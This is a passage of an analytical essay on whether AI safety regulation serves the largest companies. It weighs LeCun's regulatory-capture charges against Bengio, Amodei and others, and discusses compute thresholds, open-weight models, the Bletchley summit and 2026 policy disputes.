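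The weakness is that somebody has to notice when a model crosses the threshold. Bengio and colleagues admit that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins. With large margins, strict rules would sometimes apply to harmless models, which is the kind of problem LeCun was worried about.

The disagreement is sharpest over licensing. TIME reported that the October version already called for requiring companies to get a licence before developing such models. LeCun rejects outright any regulation of research and development, which would include this requirement. The paper also called for governments to exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic work, so the requirement would not have affected most researchers. It would have applied to the few laboratories, including Meta's, that train the largest models.

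### What governments did

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, took a position between the two camps a week after the interview. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the "UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", an argument close to LeCun's.

But Sunak took the danger more seriously than LeCun did. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and said that leaders had a responsibility to act on such warnings, though people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet. He didn't name LeCun, but acknowledged that some experts "think it will never happen at all". He said companies should not be "marking their own homework" and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

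Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak was wrong. He wrote in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), published the same day, that researchers understood a good deal about how AI works and what harm it does. He argued that waiting would let companies decide what was possible and appropriate to regulate. He pointed out that Europe's 1995 Data Protection Directive had set rules for automated data processing long before modern AI, and that laws against discrimination apply whatever technology a company uses.

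His examples are better precedents than the jet for privacy and discrimination, where legislators know which values they want to protect. They are less useful for loss of control, where people broadly agree on the aim but it is hard to know what to require of engineers.

Like LeCun, Mittelstadt's Oxford colleague Matthias Holweg thought fears of extinction were misplaced. He still wanted regulation, because AI systems were determining who got access to finance and education. So a person can agree with LeCun about extinction without agreeing that it was too early to regulate.

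Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, agreed with LeCun on both points. Just before the summit he compared the fears to a "moral panic" like those over video games, radio and the bicycle, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. He also recalled forecasts from ten years earlier that there would soon be no truck drivers left, and noted that America now had a shortage of them. This was a fair criticism of bad forecasting, but driverless vehicles did arrive, only later than enthusiasts had predicted, so the example supports patience better than it supports dismissing the technology.

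LeCun and Bengio both attended the summit. Bengio told DW that companies should have to show that their models are safe before building them, and that the models coming in 2024 could already be "very dangerous". In hindsight, the warning about 2024 looks premature. In July 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, LeCun could still tell Thompson with some justification that language models had not done much harm.

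The 28 countries at Bletchley Park, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration closer to Bengio's view of the danger than to LeCun's. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023) recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. It named problems of control as one source of risk and called understanding these risks especially urgent. But it created no binding rules and asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

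On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed joint testing of the next generation of models. The UK government's statement (2023) lists Meta, LeCun's employer, among the companies. Meta thus endorsed a role for governments in examining models before release, a stage that LeCun's distinction between research and products doesn't clearly cover.

At the closing press conference, Sunak said that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" eventually, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). He wanted evidence from testing first, because legislation takes time and a government needs to know exactly what it is legislating for. Five days later the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill, as Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) noted.

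World leaders at the summit commissioned a shared scientific assessment to gather evidence, and Bengio chaired its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Sunak's testing plan relied on the companies' goodwill. He said, "So far we've got the co-operation we need," though the agreement gave him no way to compel a company to take part if it stopped cooperating.

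## Do safety rules mainly serve the largest companies?

LeCun's third claim was that leading AI companies wanted safety rules to keep competitors out. He told the Financial Times that these companies were "incredibly arrogant" to think only they could be trusted with AI.

Besides market share, LeCun was worried about control over information, because he expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants. In a post that DailyAI quoted, he warned that if governments regulated open-source AI "out of existence", a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would "control people's entire digital diet". In his United Nations speech, according to Belshaw's transcript, he said that every AI system is biased, so people need many different assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers.

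LeCun also expanded on his comparison with the early internet in that speech. In the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. A few years later, cheap standard hardware running open-source software had replaced those products. LeCun expects the same to happen in AI because open systems are cheaper and easier to adapt.

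LeCun is right that the internet runs on open software. That software made it cheap to start a website, but Google and Facebook also built their businesses on it and came to dominate search and social media, which let a few companies decide what billions of people saw. Open models may be necessary for the diversity LeCun wants, but they probably aren't enough.

### How a rule can protect the companies it restrains

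The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that in his model, companies already leading a market support strict rules such as licensing because the rules block newcomers.

Safety rules can favor the largest companies even when they treat everyone alike. If every AI developer had to spend $2 million a year on safety tests, a startup with a $10 million budget would spend 20% of it on them, while a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.02%. The large company might happily pay because the rule puts a much heavier burden on its small rival.

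*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turns a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. If revenue stays the same, compliance must already have cost 10% of revenue, so the figure fits a heavily regulated business better than a typical software startup. Still, the direction of the effect is clear enough. Officials also depend on the industry for expertise, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes regulatory capture more likely in fast-moving fields such as AI.

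Aviation, LeCun's favourite comparison, is a case where regulation did protect established companies. A 1938 US law gave airlines that already flew scheduled services the right to continue, and made everyone else apply for permission. Over the next 40 years, the agency in charge, soon known as the Civil Aeronautics Board, admitted no new trunk airlines (carriers on the main domestic routes). American, Delta and United, the three largest US airlines in 2026, were all among those the law allowed to continue.

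But the board controlled routes and fares, while from 1940 a separate agency handled most safety matters. When Congress deregulated the airline market in 1978, it kept the safety rules. The case is good evidence against letting officials decide who may enter a market, but it is much weaker evidence about aircraft inspections.

LeCun was objecting to a kind of regulation that influential people were proposing in 2023. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models, and Bengio and Hinton's October paper also called for licensing. In July, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would concentrate power.

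### The quarrel of October 2023

Ten days after the interview, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He was replying to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had called for a pause in AI development and had written on X that nobody could refute the arguments for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun answered that the three executives were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", Futurism reported, and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

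Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made a harsher accusation. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory".

Hinton's reply is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't answer LeCun. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun told him that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open models. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers support it because it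 increases their own sales, whether or not the Baptists are sincere.

LeCun was also inconsistent about whether the companies were sincere. He posted that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". But VentureBeat also quoted him as saying that he hadn't used the word "lying", and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. This milder version is more plausible. It also makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to disprove, because a company can believe in a danger and still profit from the rules against it. Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture.

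Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called talk of extinction a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products and strengthen their position. She and others thought it distracted people from present problems such as copyright theft and lost jobs. Like LeCun, she thought the largest companies benefited, but her complaint is a reason for stricter rules on what companies, including Meta, already do.

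### What the companies lobbied for

Casey Newton took the other side in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the Bletchley summit. He argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and noted that even challengers to the big companies were asking governments to step in. He compared his opponents' view to letting anyone buy a newly invented hammer and punishing those who hit others with it. That works for hammers because one attacker can do only so much damage before the police arrive, but people who fear AI-assisted biological weapons don't think it would work for such weapons.

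The journalist Garrison Lovely examined Ng's theory in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024 by collecting what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Elon Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely asked why more of these leaders weren't spreading fear of extinction if it helped their companies.

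This is a strong reply to Ng, who had blamed "large tech companies", but a weaker one to LeCun, who had named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives at all three companies had warned of extinction. Altman's record can also be read cynically. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but by November 2023, when OpenAI was far richer, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Lovely accepted that somebody might have exploited the fear for gain, but guessed that Altman had believed his own warning in 2015.

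Lobbying on actual bills is better evidence than interviews. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over severe harm. Google, OpenAI, Meta and LeCun opposed it. After amendments softened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models.

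Two of the three companies that LeCun had accused of seeking strict rules thus joined his own employer in opposing the bill. His accusation could still be partly right, because OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and a company can oppose a state law that exposes it to lawsuits while hoping for a national licence that protects it. But their opposition suggests that these companies disliked being regulated more than they valued any protection the bill might have given them.

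Wei and colleagues found a similar worry in 17 interviews they held in early 2024 with specialists in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The researchers also observe that many companies that support AI rules in public are much less supportive in private.

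The study's seventeen interviews record informed opinion, but they can't measure actual regulatory capture. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured at all. Still, the study's broad definition of capture is useful. It covers any rule that serves private interests over the public's because of industry influence, whether the rule is too strict or too lax. By that definition, Meta could capture a regulator too. One of the study's examples is an attempt to weaken the EU's AI Act by defining its open-source exemption very broadly.

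In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of companies using methods to gain influence over regulation. One of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation, which is close to LeCun's argument. How often the argument appears doesn't show whether it is false in a particular case. The researchers also report pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", and name Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the people behind the pledges.

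### Which models the rules covered

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later LeCun repeated on X that he opposed regulating research, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels".

The order set a reporting threshold for training compute, the arithmetic a computer performs to train a model, at 10²⁶ operations. A company training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, security and safety test results, but didn't need permission to proceed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

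A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the following figures for the largest versions of two Meta models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of US threshold (10²⁶) | Share of EU threshold (10²⁵) |
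|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.84% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% | 380% |

When LeCun complained, Meta's best open model was about 120 times too small to fall under the American rule. Even Llama 3.1 would have fallen below the rule's threshold. It would also have been exempt from Senate Bill 1047, which used the same threshold and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

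Llama 3.1 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. It also spares open-source developers some documentation, but they lose most of that relief if their model counts as a systemic risk.

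High thresholds largely remove the fixed-cost problem, because a startup with a $10 million budget can't train a model that crosses them. If the $2 million of safety tests applied only to training runs costing at least $100 million, the tests would add at most 2% to the cost. LeCun has a point that the numbers are arbitrary. Better training methods get more ability out of the same compute, and the largest Llama used 45 times as much compute as its predecessor from a year earlier, so a threshold set for the largest models can soon cover ordinary ones.

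LeCun's argument is stronger when applied to the people who use open models. A startup that builds on Llama doesn't have to comply with these rules itself, but it loses its free model if Meta stops releasing one because of them.

### Open models and Meta's interest

Meta had commercial reasons to give its models away. It earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models wasn't its business. Releasing Llama for free therefore cost Meta little revenue and put pressure on OpenAI and Google, which did sell access.

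Meta's commitment to open models also proved less firm than LeCun's. In 2026 Zuckerberg said the company would "resume" releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*. He told Axios he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk others were discussing.

Wei and colleagues list LeCun among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seemed to serve their own interests. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2023, when he worked for Meta, but he has kept his views since leaving. He now promotes Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a shared open model by exchanging parameters but not data. He told the United Nations that he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea and that it "didn't quite fly". Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that his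 new company also favours open source, so he still has a stake in openness.

Openness has benefits whatever Meta's motives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify them more freely than closed ones. Businesses can also run an open model on their own machines, so no supplier can cut them off.

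Critics worry about open models because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or change the safeguards, but can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. Hinton mocked LeCun's position by proposing to "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". The comparison is unfair to Llama 2, which was not a weapon, but it does raise the central issue of whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on the ability in question. In software, defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. Amodei fears that biology will be different, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

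LeCun told the United Nations that such dangers are "very widely overstated". If he is right, restrictions on open models would mostly protect the companies that sell closed ones. But other forces also concentrate the market, and they would remain even if governments repealed every AI rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the dominance of a few companies to economies of scale and to the cost of building the best models, which could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

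### From the June ban to the November accusation

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable, the two most advanced models from Anthropic, one of the companies LeCun had accused. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the government's new powers over such models as a licensing system in practice.

LeCun condemned the ban at a trade fair in Paris. Kitson reports that he compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was defending access to a rival's closed models, which suggests that he objects to such controls on principle.

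The episode does not fit easily with his theory of capture. Critics said Anthropic had helped bring the ban on itself, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). A Financial Times analysis found that five in every 1,000 words the company published that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate. If Anthropic meant its warnings to win government protection, they backfired badly.

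A month later, the success of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, set off a fight over whether to restrict such models. PPC Land reported that about 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Signatories included Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

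LeCun criticized Amodei again on 22 November, writing on X that he had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2 in order to "stay in control". Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun was reacting to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or recall an open model.

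OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is a fair example of excessive caution. In February 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research, the company held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. According to *A Turing laureate's sharp verdict on the head of Anthropic* (Guancha, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Cornell researchers later had people rate the credibility of the model's output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half the size, already public, scored 6.72, so holding back the full model had achieved very little. But a mistaken warning isn't evidence of a plan to outlaw competitors, and LeCun offered no other support for that claim.

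Amodei had already answered the charge in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would shield American AI companies from competition, he added, but would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He asked instead for three things:

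- Tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.
- Action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's.
- Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from startups and universities.

This is a direct denial, and Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with its request for tests. The company backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and penalize companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. The exemption also addresses LeCun's concern about small developers.

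Anthropic would still gain from its proposals. Limits on distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors, and a test that treats open and closed models alike could be harder for open ones to pass. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company that keeps its model closed might pass by monitoring users and blocking suspicious requests, but a company that releases its weights can't promise to do that. For the most capable models, the test could amount to the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want. Whether that would be regulatory capture or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous the models are, which LeCun and Amodei also dispute.
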